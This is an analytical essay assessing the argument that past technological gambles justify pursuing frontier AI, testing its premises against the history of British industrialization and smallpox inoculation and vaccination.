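# Earlier Generations' Risky Innovations and What They Passed On to Their Descendants

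## What is the argument from past gambles?

The argument from past gambles is a case for going ahead with advanced artificial intelligence. Its proponents reason that earlier generations took large technological risks and their descendants live better for it and are glad, so people today may take a comparable risk with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Investors, economists and newspaper columnists have all used the argument, mostly in a sentence or two and without spelling out the steps. Their examples range from fire to the Internet. Industrialization, vaccination, nuclear power and fossil fuels are the most useful tests, because each put large numbers of people at risk and has lasted long enough for later generations to live with the results.

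A gamble here is a course of action whose outcome is uncertain and could be seriously bad, whether or not the people who take it see the risk. A couple who buy a house without a survey are gambling, even if it never occurs to them that the foundations might be rotten. The definition includes unseen risks because little of the history would count otherwise. Few of the people who first burned coal in steam engines can have thought they were risking anything on behalf of their great-grandchildren.

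### The argument in use

The most common form of the argument is that technology has had good results so far. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, granted that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but called history a helpful guide. The full title includes the claim that "tech makes lives better, not worse". A columnist in The Washington Times (2026) wrote that whoever controls the new economy will probably become very rich and very powerful, as happened with steam engines and railroads, but that what matters is whether everyone ends up better off. On that question, the columnist found "ample guidance" in the history of farming, iron, ships and moveable type. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, credited human intelligence with raising living standards roughly ten-thousandfold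 over four thousand years, and he expects AI to add to that intelligence.

The argument easily moves from the results of past gambles to how people later feel about them. Vijay Pande (2023), a partner at Andreessen's firm, wrote in *Fortune* that few people think we would be better off without electricity or cars. He then predicted how people in the 2050s will feel about AI when they look back: "In 30 years, we'll think the same about A.I."

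Andreessen also wrote that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the Internet. He said that people have feared mass unemployment since the mechanical loom, each time insisting that this time was different, yet that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) found a recurring cycle of wonder, then fear, then legislation, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT. In his view, the legislation protects established firms and stifles experiment.

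A record of false alarms is evidence of how reliable the people who raised them were, but it doesn't settle how much good a technology did, and a technology can do harm in ways nobody warned of. Andreessen conceded that many new technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He relied on the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old warnings about new inventions. The critic Alan Jacobs, annotating a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where in the archive those people were.

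The economist Tyler Cowen argued instead from how little people can foresee, in a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era had much idea either. Printing helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also led to the writings of Lenin and Hitler and perhaps contributed to the Wars of Religion. Cowen said he would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat" if he were redoing history. He concluded that "radical agnosticism" was the right attitude to AI. He thought every specific scenario was unlikely, including extinction, and that people who argue at length about doom talk themselves into the illusion that the future is predictable. He added that destruction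 is easier to describe than the many ways in which things hold together.

Not knowing how AI will turn out is not in itself a reason to go ahead with it. Cowen anticipated this objection, comparing it to boarding a plane with no idea whether it could land, and replied that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. He argued that Americans have lived most of their lives in relative physical safety and without radical technological change, and that at least the absence of such change is ending whatever anyone decides. The remaining choice is whether to gain something from the disruption. He thought AI might bring immense benefits, help with other dangers to humanity's survival, and prolong American leadership, while waiting might hand the lead to China. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he also supports (and has helped to fund) work on alignment, the effort to make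 AI systems do what people intend. The writer Scott Alexander soon disputed the idea that uncertainty about AI should be reassuring.

The boldest version of the argument holds that even if AI ends the world as people now know it, this has happened before. As farming spread, war, slavery and displacement wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures, and to their members that was the end of everything that mattered. Humanity carried on, and people alive today are mostly glad of what followed. On this view, the human species may one day look the way a single hunter-gatherer band looks now, as one part of a wider community of minds, many of them digital. Defenders of the argument conclude that losing a familiar world is an ordinary consequence of progress, and that the present generation should be willing to accept it as earlier people did. Someone can hold this view and still expect humans and AI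 systems to live together peacefully, and want people to work towards that.

These claims are easily confused, and some are in tension with each other. If nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do, then Pande's forecast of contentment in thirty years is no more credible than a forecast of ruin. Not all of these writers accept that there is a gamble to take. Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error", because he sees AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, with no goals of its own. He uses history mainly to explain why people worry. Those who speak of losing a world, by contrast, accept that the stakes are enormous, and they need past examples to show that such stakes are acceptable.

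### The five premises

Put together in its fullest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Earlier generations took large technological risks.
2. People who lived later gained from those risks on balance.
3. Those later people approve of the risks.
4. Gain or approval of this kind shows that the risks were acceptable.
5. Frontier AI is similar to the earlier cases in the respects that matter.

These premises imply that people today are permitted to take a comparable risk with frontier AI. Andreessen made a stronger claim when he called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation" to our children and our future. To support that claim, he would need a further premise, such as that delay does serious harm of its own. The argument needs all five premises, so refuting any one of them defeats it, but that would not show that the risk is unacceptable. Cowen's point about China, for example,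 would still stand if every historical comparison failed.

The premise that earlier generations took large risks requires that something serious was at stake and that somebody chose to take the risk. The premise fails for an innovation that never threatened much. It also largely fails for one that spread without anybody being in a position to choose, because there is then no decision for people today to copy.

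Whether later people gain on balance depends on the whole bequest, meaning all the knowledge, wealth and institutions an innovation passes on to them, as well as the damage and continuing risk. Similarly, children who inherit a farm also inherit its mortgage and the risk that its rusting fuel tank will leak.

A transition cost is harm to people who live through a technological change before its benefits arrive. Those who benefit later are often different people. When a city digs up a shopping street for two years to build a metro line, some shopkeepers go out of business, and the ones who open afterwards get the passengers. The handloom weavers are the standard historical example. In Libertarian Alliance's *The Pessimists Have Been Wrong for Two Hundred Years* (2026), a polemic from a British group, the weavers lose their trade and the descendants of "those supposedly ruined workers" live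 longer, eat better and travel further. Both claims can be true. Whether the overall result is positive depends on whether the weavers are counted along with their descendants, and the premise as stated covers only later people.

The premise also depends on what later people's situation is compared with. They may be far better off than their ancestors were and still worse off than they would have been if the same technology had come more slowly or with more care. The premise fails if, after counting the damage and remaining risks they inherited along with the benefits, later people are worse off than they would have been had the earlier generation held back. An optimist who also wants to defend the speed of a past change has the harder task of showing that the change left later people better off than a slower or safer version would have.

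In this argument, to approve of an earlier choice is to prefer, looking back, that it was made as it was. A woman who is glad that her grandparents emigrated approves of their emigrating. If she wishes they had taken a safer ship, she approves of the move but not of the way they made it. Pande's remark about electricity and cars blurs the same distinction, since a person can want to keep the car and still wish that the first drivers had had seat belts.

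People who benefit from an ancestor's gamble often approve of it, but an heir may be ashamed of how the family made its fortune. People may also admire a grandfather's gamble that left them no better off. The premise would fail if evidence showed that later people who understood the choice and its downsides would rather their ancestors had chosen differently. If they were deeply divided, an optimist would have to say whose approval counts.

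The first three premises describe what happened and how people feel about it. The fourth moves from these to a judgement about whether the choice was justified. A choice can be judged ex ante, by what people could know before the outcome, or ex post, by how things turned out. A man who drives home drunk and arrives unhurt made a bad choice ex ante, even though it turned out well ex post.

Gain and approval both come after a risk is taken. A generation deciding what to do about AI has to choose before it knows the outcome, so an optimist has to explain how later gain and approval bear on the earlier decision. There are two ways to do this. One is to hold that the outcome, or the gratitude of those who inherit it, itself makes a risk acceptable. The other, more modest, is to hold that good outcomes are evidence that the odds were better than they looked, and that good odds justified the choice.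 The premise fails as a general rule if some risks were wrong to take even though they turned out well and everyone was later glad of them.

For the argument from past gambles to work, AI need only resemble earlier gambles, such as the steam engine, in the features that made them acceptable, if they were. The feature in dispute is usually how bad the worst outcome could be. A recoverable harm, however large, leaves people who can correct course. If a kitchen fire guts a house but the family gets out, they can rebuild and install a smoke alarm. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Everyday life has no true example, but a farming family that eats the last of its seed corn in a valley with no other seed comes close to the second kind. They all survive the winter but can never grow another crop.

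The comparison fails if frontier AI carries a real chance of existential catastrophe and the earlier technologies threatened only harm that humanity could recover from. Optimists have answered this objection in different ways. Andreessen denied that AI could have a motive to attack humanity. Cowen called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", on a par with every other future anyone might imagine. Those who compare humanity to a hunter-gatherer band question the definition of existential catastrophe, and ask why the end of one species should count as the loss of most of what matters.

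Estimates of the danger depend on the same definition. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has put the chance that all intelligent life goes extinct this century at around 1%, partly because complex life has been so resilient over hundreds of millions of years. His estimate does not cover a future in which AI systems outlive humanity, though that would count as an existential catastrophe under the definition above.

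## Did industrialization leave later people better off, and who paid for it?

Industrialization, the move from farms and hand tools to factories, coal and steam, began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. It is the best example optimists have, because later people are better off by almost every measure. Average income, adjusted for inflation, is more than ten times what it was in 1800, both in Britain and worldwide. In 1800, more than four in ten children worldwide died before the age of five, as did between a quarter and a third of children in Britain. Today fewer than one in 25 die that young worldwide, and fewer than one in 200 in Britain. Life expectancy at birth has risen from about 30 years to about 73 worldwide, and from about 40 to about 81 in Britain. The share of the world's people living in extreme poverty, too poor to be sure of food and basic shelter, has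 fallen from at least three-quarters in 1820 to about one in ten now.

The early figures are rough, especially outside Europe, but the improvement is far too large for errors in them to explain. It is harder to say how much of it industrialization caused, because the same two centuries also brought vaccines, sewers, antibiotics and the vote, which factories did not produce by themselves.

### Factories and sewers

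Steam and machinery contributed most clearly to the rise in income, though even there the effect was slow. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much, and firms had to move their workers into factories before they could get the full benefit.

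Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, describes two rises in English life expectancy. The first, from about 1760 to 1820, was due partly to inoculation and then vaccination against smallpox, and apparently also to changes in how mothers fed their infants. Life expectancy then stayed roughly level until the 1870s, when it began a rise that has continued since.

The second rise began as towns were starting to spend heavily on water and sewers. Chapman (2017), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900*, compared town councils' outstanding loans, most of which paid for water, sewers and streets, with local death rates. This spending accounted for 22–25% of the fall in death rates by the most cautious estimate. However, councils tended to borrow most where people were sickest, which makes the spending look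 less useful than it was. Chapman tried to correct for this by using each town's investment in one decade to predict its investment in the next, which raised the estimate to 54–60%. The correction assumes that earlier investment affects deaths only through the later investment figure, which is hard to be sure of because a sewer keeps working after the town has repaid the loan.

Other studies support the view that sanitation and clean water reduced mortality, but not a precise estimate of how much. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* measured English towns' spending on construction rather than their debt. It associated sewers with lower death rates after 1880, and water supply with fewer deaths among infants and children between 1845 and 1884. *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* linked water filtration to a useful but modest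 11–12% reduction in infant mortality in 25 American cities between 1900 and 1940.

Industry helped make the sewers possible by supplying cheap iron pipes, steam pumps and a richer population to tax. But Britain had much of that wealth for decades before its councils spent it, and the Romans had built aqueducts without steam engines. Towns with similar problems made different choices. Hull and Sunderland had about the same life expectancy in the 1860s. By the 1890s Hull was spending roughly twice as much per head on sanitation as Sunderland, according to Chapman, and its people were living three years longer.

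In *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport* (2020), the historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney attribute the improvement mainly to politics, through public health measures that began in earnest in the late 1860s. Many working men in the towns had gained the vote in 1867. If Szreter and Mooney are right, part of the benefit to later people came from a public decision to clean up after industry, and industrial growth alone would not have produced it.

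### Engels' pause

British workers waited a long time for higher pay as well. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (what a worker's pay would buy) rose by only 12% and did not rise at all between 1800 and 1830. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of the English working class in 1845, around when the pause was ending. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

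The wage figures come from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, who divided manual workers' average money earnings by a cost-of-living index. The result depends heavily on that index, and Gregory Clark, using a different one, concluded that wages grew faster than Feinstein thought. Clark also estimates that output per person rose by 29% between 1760 and 1860, compared with Crafts's estimate of 73%. On Clark's figures, workers gained more from the industrial revolution than anyone else did.

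Allen rejects this, partly because of how Clark estimated national income around 1801. Clark used rents on newly let property, which inflation during the Napoleonic Wars had pushed above what most tenants were paying. Allen also points out that Clark's own wage series contains a pause, though a shallower one. So the dispute is mainly about how little workers gained in these decades, and even the optimistic series shows that their gains were delayed.

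Whether workers had to wait for higher wages matters more for the argument from past gambles. In Allen's model, the new machines made capital scarce and very profitable. Profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%, and labour's share fell from about 60% to around half. Owners saved and invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise along with output. Allen concludes that wages could not have kept pace from the start, because growth depended on the owners' savings. On this account, workers financed their grandchildren's prosperity by forgoing higher wages, without being asked.

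An older explanation is bad luck and bad policy. Poor harvests and the wars with France pushed up food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept bread expensive until 1846. If those were the main causes, later people could have had the same machines and most of the same wealth with less hardship during the transition.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disagrees with Allen about how national income was divided, and found that labour's share changed little. Prices explain how wages could lag behind output without labour's share falling. Suppose a mill hand's weekly pay buys either ten yards of cloth or ten loaves. If the price of cloth halves, the same pay is worth twenty yards, so the mill owner gives up twice as much of what the mill makes. The mill hand, who mostly buys bread, can still afford only ten loaves. In the 2020 working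 paper, Crafts advised economists to "look elsewhere" for an example of labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share.

Growth was also slow at first. According to a summary of Crafts's results by ITIF (2020), an American think tank, wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by only 16%, so there was not much extra output to share. The gap between wage and output growth looks much wider in Allen's figures because they run to 1840. Economic historians broadly agree that ordinary workers had little more to spend for about two generations, but they still disagree about whether the machines were the cause.

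National averages hide much better and much worse cases. The spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheap, which increased demand for weavers and raised their wages. Then the power loom arrived, and Engels, as Kishtainy recounts, found handloom weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day for collapsing pay, with little other work available. The same wave of invention had enriched the trade and then destroyed it within the memory of people who joined in the good years.

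### Towns, smoke and child labour

A worker can earn the same wage and still be worse off if the air is filthy or the children are dying. Historians have looked for such losses in people's heights, because adult height partly reflects diet and illness in childhood. An essay in UnHerd reports that British heights fell to one of their lowest levels ever, and that in 1790 rich boys were over five inches taller than poor ones. But much of the evidence comes from army recruits, and a volunteer army attracts men who lack better offers. When strong, tall labourers can earn good wages elsewhere, recruits get shorter even if the population does not. Heights are therefore an unreliable measure of how most people were doing.

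Burial and registration records are better evidence, though historians disagree about them too. Szreter and Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in towns of more than 100,000 people was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. They saw this as a collapse specific to fast-growing industrial towns, whose authorities had failed to provide decent water, drains and housing. Davenport replied that the estimate for the 1830s relied on Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s on Liverpool and Manchester. Davenport found that more young children did die in those decades, but the rise also reached remote farming parishes, lasted until about 1870, and is consistent with the spread of a deadlier form of scarlet fever.

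Szreter and Mooney answered that scarlet fever came too late to explain the rise in mortality, since the disease had no significant recorded impact until the 1840s and was deadliest from the 1850s. Davenport applied their method in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, still found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy, and presented new evidence of scarlet fever deaths by the late 1830s. The same rise occurred in country parishes, which seriously weakens the idea that factory towns caused it.

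Even so, the towns were unhealthy. Davenport's figures imply that almost half of all children in central Liverpool in the late 1840s died before their fifth birthday. In the district around Eastry, in rural Kent, about one in six did. Officials probably failed to record some births in Liverpool, which would make the first figure too high, but not by enough to explain the gap. Historians call this difference the urban mortality penalty. It existed long before factories, but industrialization moved millions of people into the places where it applied.

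Industry clearly caused part of the urban mortality penalty through coal smoke. Nobody measured air pollution at the time, so Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, estimated it from each district's mix of industries and the amount of coal each industry used per worker. Because smoky districts might also have been poorer or more crowded, they compared places just downwind of heavy coal users with similar places just upwind, and found more deaths downwind. Infant mortality was 6–8% higher in a district with coal use one standard deviation above average, which means clearly but not exceptionally smoky. Industrial coal explained about a third of the urban mortality penalty in the 1850s. In the worst cities, such as Manchester and Sheffield, it shortened life expectancy by more than 5%, according to the Economic History Society's *Effects of Coal-Based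 Air Pollution on Mortality Rates* (2018).

Coal smoke kept getting worse even as the water improved. In *Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century*, Hanlon estimated that the growth in industrial coal use between 1851 and 1900 took at least 0.57 years off life expectancy. The health gains at the end of the century therefore came despite this pollution. Burning coal also began to warm the climate, harming people who lived much later.

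Some of the harm fell on children. The economic historian Jane Humphries studied more than 600 autobiographies by working-class men and found that boys started work younger during the industrial revolution than before or after it, at around ten on average. Many started because their father had died, left or could not earn enough. Autobiographies overrepresent people who survived and learned to write, so the boys who fared worst are probably missing. Child labour existed long before industrialization, and most of these boys did not work in cotton mills, but industrialization increased the demand for child workers before Parliament and rising wages reduced it. Later increases in adult wages could not restore the years of childhood these boys had spent working.

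### Enslaved cotton workers

Some of the people industrialization harmed most never lived in Britain. Cotton was the leading industry of the industrial revolution, and by 1860 the American South supplied around three-quarters of Britain's raw cotton. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. As cotton spread west, slaveholders moved or sold roughly a million people away from the older states, often splitting up families. The descendants of British weavers who lost their trade at least lived in a rich country and could vote, while the descendants of enslaved workers faced a century of legal discrimination after emancipation.

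Historians have long disagreed about how much British industry depended on slavery. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from the slave trade and the sugar colonies helped finance British industry. Later economists calculated that slave-trading profits were too small a part of British investment to explain the Industrial Revolution. Williams's defenders reply that this calculation leaves out the plantations, shipping and related export markets.

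Britain could probably have industrialized on cotton grown by free workers, though at a higher price and perhaps more slowly. When the American Civil War cut off supplies in the 1860s, Lancashire mills closed and many workers went hungry, but the industry turned to India and Egypt for cotton and survived. By about 1880 the American South was growing more cotton without slavery than it ever had with it, though many growers were sharecroppers deep in debt.

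That conclusion does little to support the argument from past gambles. If slavery was essential to industrialization, the gains to later people depended on a crime against millions who had no part in those gains. If it was not, those millions suffered for cheaper cloth and quicker profits, and later people could have had most of their inheritance without slavery. Either way, anyone who calls industrialization a successful gamble has to say whether they are counting the harm to enslaved people.

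### The people who never saw the gains

The table shows the delay by birth cohort, meaning all the people born in a given year. It lists which cohorts would have died before each gain arrived, assuming that industrialization began in 1760, wages caught up with output in about 1840, and death rates began their lasting fall in about 1870. Life expectancy at birth was roughly 40, but someone who survived childhood might expect to reach 60.

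| Gain | Cohorts that missed it, if they lived to 40 | Cohorts that missed it, if they lived to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages rising with output (about 1840) | 1760–1800 | 1760–1780 |
| Lasting fall in death rates (about 1870) | 1760–1830 | 1760–1810 |

That makes between 20 and 70 years of births, or between four million and more than twenty million people in England alone. Industry did not harm all of these people. Many would have died in infancy anyway, and some enjoyed cheap cotton shirts or did well as spinners, engineers and shopkeepers. But for one to three generations, a typical working family could have heard that the new machines would make everyone richer without ever seeing it happen.

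The benefits of farming took far longer to arrive. People in the Middle East began to grow crops more than ten thousand years ago, and people in several other regions later did so independently. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming about nine centuries ago, the farmers' skeletons show many more defects in tooth enamel, a sign of childhood hunger or illness, and more bone damage from infection and anaemia than earlier skeletons do. A team led by Stephanie Marciniak compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. The early farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than expected.

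Skeletal evidence can be misleading, though, because a child who dies quickly of an infection leaves a clean skeleton, while one who survives years of illness leaves a scarred one. More scars could therefore mean that more sick children were surviving. The height evidence is less open to that objection, and it agrees with the skeletal evidence.

Farming spread anyway because it fed more people per acre. Settled mothers could have children closer together, so the extra food went into a larger population rather than better meals. Farmers could then outnumber and displace their neighbours whether or not they were happier. Whether this counts as a gain depends partly on how valuable the additional lives are.

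Some critics of technological optimism cite both farming and industrialization. They accept that both were good in the long run, but say that farming harmed most of the people who lived through the change for about ten thousand years, and industrialization did so for about a century. They suggest that technologies that change how people produce and organize things tend to strengthen the powerful first, while vaccines or washing machines help their users directly. They expect AI to bring a similar bad period, even if it turns out well in the end.

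This is a good answer to the claim that technology has always made people better off, because "always" includes the people of 1800. It is weaker as a forecast, because farming and industrialization are only two cases, and critics chose them partly because the harm was so large. Electricity and the telephone spread with much less misery. The ten-thousand-year delay also ended because of a new set of inventions, rather than because farming finally started to work. The benefits of farming are therefore as hard to separate from later changes as the benefits of factories are from those of sewers.

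### Did anyone choose it?

Britain industrialized through many separate decisions by mill owners to buy spinning machines, landowners to dig mines, and families to move to Manchester. Nobody decided on industrialization as a whole, so people today have no single decision to copy. The mill owners were gambling mainly with their own money, in the hope of profit for themselves, but their neighbours breathed the smoke. Industrialization as a whole was a gamble only in the broad sense that people's combined choices exposed everyone to an uncertain and possibly terrible outcome.

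At times, though, people with power did choose. In the 1810s, textile workers known as Luddites, many of them highly skilled, smashed the machines that threatened their trades. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, the government sent around 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Large majorities in both houses of Parliament supported the measures. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites in a textile workforce of up to a million, and the public, which stood to gain from cheaper cloth, gave them little support.

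Very few working people could vote for Parliament during Britain's industrialization. Parliament could have slowed the adoption of machines, taxed them, or compensated the people who lost their livelihoods. In 1833 it voted £20 million to compensate slave owners for the loss of their slaves, but it set up no such fund for the handloom weavers. Anyone who cites industrialization as a precedent for optimism should explain which of these decisions people today ought to copy.

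### Life before the factories

Optimists counter, with strong evidence, that life was already harsh before industrialization. Davenport reports that in mid-eighteenth-century London, 300 to 400 of every thousand babies died before their first birthday. Even in small market towns of two or three thousand people, the figure was often above 200. By 1850, infant mortality in the notorious slums of Liverpool and Manchester was no higher than it had been in those market towns a century earlier. Estimates of life expectancy in eighteenth-century London range from 18 to 22 years, so the disputed 29 or 30 for the worst industrial towns would have been an improvement. England's lowest life expectancy in the past five centuries came between about 1650 and 1750, before there were any factories.

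Flat wages also look better when compared with what happened during earlier population growth. When England's population grew quickly in the sixteenth century, real wages fell a long way because more people were competing for work and for food from the same land. Between 1760 and 1830 the population roughly doubled, but wages did not fall. Without industry, the weavers' children might well have been poorer still. Allen notes that eighteenth-century wages in Britain and the Low Countries were the highest in Europe and Asia, so any fall would have started from an unusually high point.

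All this makes it hard to wish that industrialization had never happened, even for the sake of the people who lived through the worst of it, but it does much less to justify the way Britain industrialized. Smoke, child labour and open sewers were not what kept wages from falling, and Britain would still have had steam engines if it had dealt with these problems in 1830 instead of 1870.

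## Was vaccination a gamble of the same kind?

Protecting people from smallpox meant deciding each time whether to put a particular person at risk, whereas nobody decided on industrialization as a whole. From the 1720s, doctors in Britain and its American colonies offered inoculation, the forerunner of vaccination. They took pus from a smallpox sore and put it into a small cut in a healthy person's skin. Most patients fell mildly ill and were then immune for life, but some died. People in China, India and the Ottoman Empire had long practiced inoculation.

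### Boston, 1721

The minister Cotton Mather heard about inoculation from Onesimus, a West African man he held as a slave, and later read about it in a report from Constantinople. When smallpox reached Boston in 1721, Mather urged the town's doctors to try it, and only Zabdiel Boylston agreed. *Remarks on the Early History of Medicine in America* describes how Boylston began by inoculating his own son and two Black servants, while preachers denounced and crowds attacked him.

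Boylston recorded the outcomes, and his figures appear in the James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox*. Of 282 people he and others inoculated, six died, or 2.1%. Of 5,759 people who caught smallpox naturally, 844 died, or 14.7%. Research History's *The Boston Smallpox Epidemic, 1721* gives 5,889 natural cases, which makes the rate 14.3%. In England, James Jurin of the Royal Society collected reports from inoculators across the country and found similar death rates, with 13 deaths among 624 inoculated people and 2,848 among 22,151 natural cases.

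The gap is large, but the two groups were not alike. Critics in England complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health. Boylston seems to have been less selective, but his patients may still have been better fed and better nursed than the average Bostonian. Six deaths is also a small number, and allowing for chance alone, natural smallpox could have been anywhere from three to fifteen times as deadly as the inoculated kind.

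The two death rates also aren't directly comparable for a healthy Bostonian deciding whether to be inoculated. Everyone who chose inoculation ran the 2% risk, while the 15% applied only to people who went on to catch smallpox. Someone with a 60% chance of catching it in their lifetime had about a 9% chance of dying of it. That is still more than four times the risk from inoculation, so the case for inoculation holds.

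More seriously, the count leaves out anyone the patients infected. Inoculated people had real smallpox and could pass it on. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, a letter in a medical journal of 1811, describes an inoculated child whose parents kept a shop in a small court. Seventeen people caught smallpox from the child, and eight of them died. The Boston physician William Douglass blamed inoculation for the speed of the 1721 epidemic. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, also from 1811, defends him on the grounds that the town's previous epidemic, nineteen years earlier, had spread more slowly and killed fewer than 400 people. But Boston had grown a good deal in between, so a faster epidemic is not surprising.

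### Bernoulli's calculation

In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to work out the effect of inoculating an entire population. A medical journal later republished his memoir in English, with a commentary by Sally Blower, as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004).

Bernoulli started with 1,300 newborn babies and a table of survival by age, which the astronomer Edmond Halley had drawn up from records in Breslau. The table shows how many people are still alive at each birthday, but not what the others died of or who has already had smallpox. Bernoulli filled the gap with three assumptions:

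- Nobody catches smallpox twice.
- Each year, one in eight of the people who have never had smallpox catch it, whatever their age.
- One in eight of those who catch it die.

From these he derived a formula for the share of people alive at age x who have never had smallpox:

share = 8 / (7e^(x/8) + 1), where e is about 2.718

The share of people who could still catch smallpox is 90% at age one, 57% at five and 6% at 24. From this, Bernoulli worked out how many people died of smallpox in each year of life. In the first year, about 137 babies catch it and 17 die, so without smallpox 1,017 babies would reach their first birthday instead of 1,000. In the second year, other diseases kill 133 of the 1,000, so at the same rate they would kill 135 of the 1,017. That leaves 882 alive at age two, compared with 855 in Halley's table. Repeating this for each year of life, Bernoulli found that without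 smallpox 644 people would be alive at age 25 instead of 565, and the average length of life would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

He then accounted for the deaths that inoculation itself would cause. If it killed one baby in 200, the average life would shorten by less than two months. He calculated that 1,300 people would live a total of 38,706 years without smallpox and 34,605 with it, so the gain would vanish only if inoculation killed 100 of every 943 babies, or 10.6%. This limit is lower than smallpox's death rate of one in eight because babies killed by inoculation would die at birth, whereas people who die of natural smallpox live for a while first. At Boston's rate of 2.1%, the average life would still be about two and a half years longer than without inoculation.

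Bernoulli knew that his second and third assumptions were too simple, but he had no figures by age. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, used later data from The Hague and Verona to show that the risk of infection peaked at around age seven and that smallpox was least deadly at around fifteen. Such corrections would change the exact gain, but they are unlikely to close a fivefold gap between the actual risk and the break-even risk.

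### D'Alembert's objection

The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert supported inoculation but disliked this way of arguing for it. In *On the Duration of Life*, he imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live to 100. Players can expect 50 years on average, more than many people could otherwise expect, yet he asked who would want to enter. Similarly, an inoculated patient might run a 1 in 300 risk of dying within a month in return for a few extra years at the end of life, when illness may spoil them. D'Alembert knew of no rule for weighing that risk against that gain.

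D'Alembert was right that an average can hide a choice nobody would make, but he misdescribed this average. Bernoulli's average gain of three years goes entirely to the children smallpox would have killed. In his table, those are about 100 of the 1,300 children, so the 4,101 extra years amount to roughly 40 years for each child who would have died, and nothing for the rest. Half of those children would have died before they were four and a half, so for a baby, the danger that inoculation removes is almost as close as the danger it adds. D'Alembert's objection is stronger for a healthy adult of thirty who has never had smallpox and may never get it.

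D'Alembert also objected that the state and the individual may reasonably disagree. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz recounts his example in *Comment sommes-nous devenus modernes*. Suppose smallpox is the only fatal disease and kills people at a steady rate up to the age of 100, so that the average life is 50 years. If inoculation kills one person in five and everyone else lives to 100, the average life rises to 80 years, and a state that looks only at totals would inoculate everybody. D'Alembert doubted that any citizen would be brave or reckless enough to agree, and he denied that a state could demand inoculation while it might kill.

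Bernoulli's memoir contains the kind of reasoning d'Alembert worried about. Bernoulli argued that inoculation would benefit society even at the break-even death rate, because the loss would fall on "children useless to the State" and more people would reach working age.

A parent's decision is harder still. Gosztonyi (2021), in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*, describes d'Alembert's example of a father who must choose for his son. If the father does nothing, smallpox may kill the boy in a few years. If he has the boy inoculated and the boy dies, the father has helped to kill him, and the good odds are no comfort. Voltaire had already mocked Europe's disagreement over inoculation. According to *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, he wrote that other Europeans thought the English mad for giving their children smallpox, while the English thought everyone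 else unnatural for leaving children to die of it.

Fewer than 100 people in Paris had chosen inoculation by 1758, according to Fressoz, and little more than 1,000 in all of France ten years later. Courts banned it in several towns because of the danger to neighbours. Supporters and opponents both appealed to future generations. One doctor thought France would fall behind England without inoculation, while an opponent predicted that it would make smallpox permanent and universal. The opponent was wrong, but the fear was reasonable while every inoculated patient could start an outbreak.

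### Cowpox

The English doctor Edward Jenner found a much safer method. Milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, seemed not to catch smallpox. In 1796 Jenner put matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into the arm of James Phipps, a labourer's eight-year-old son. Some weeks later he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy didn't develop the disease. Jenner could run this test only because inoculation had already made it normal to give people smallpox on purpose. He published his results in 1798, and vaccination, named after the Latin for cow, soon spread around the world. It rarely killed anyone and, unlike inoculation, couldn't spread smallpox to neighbours.

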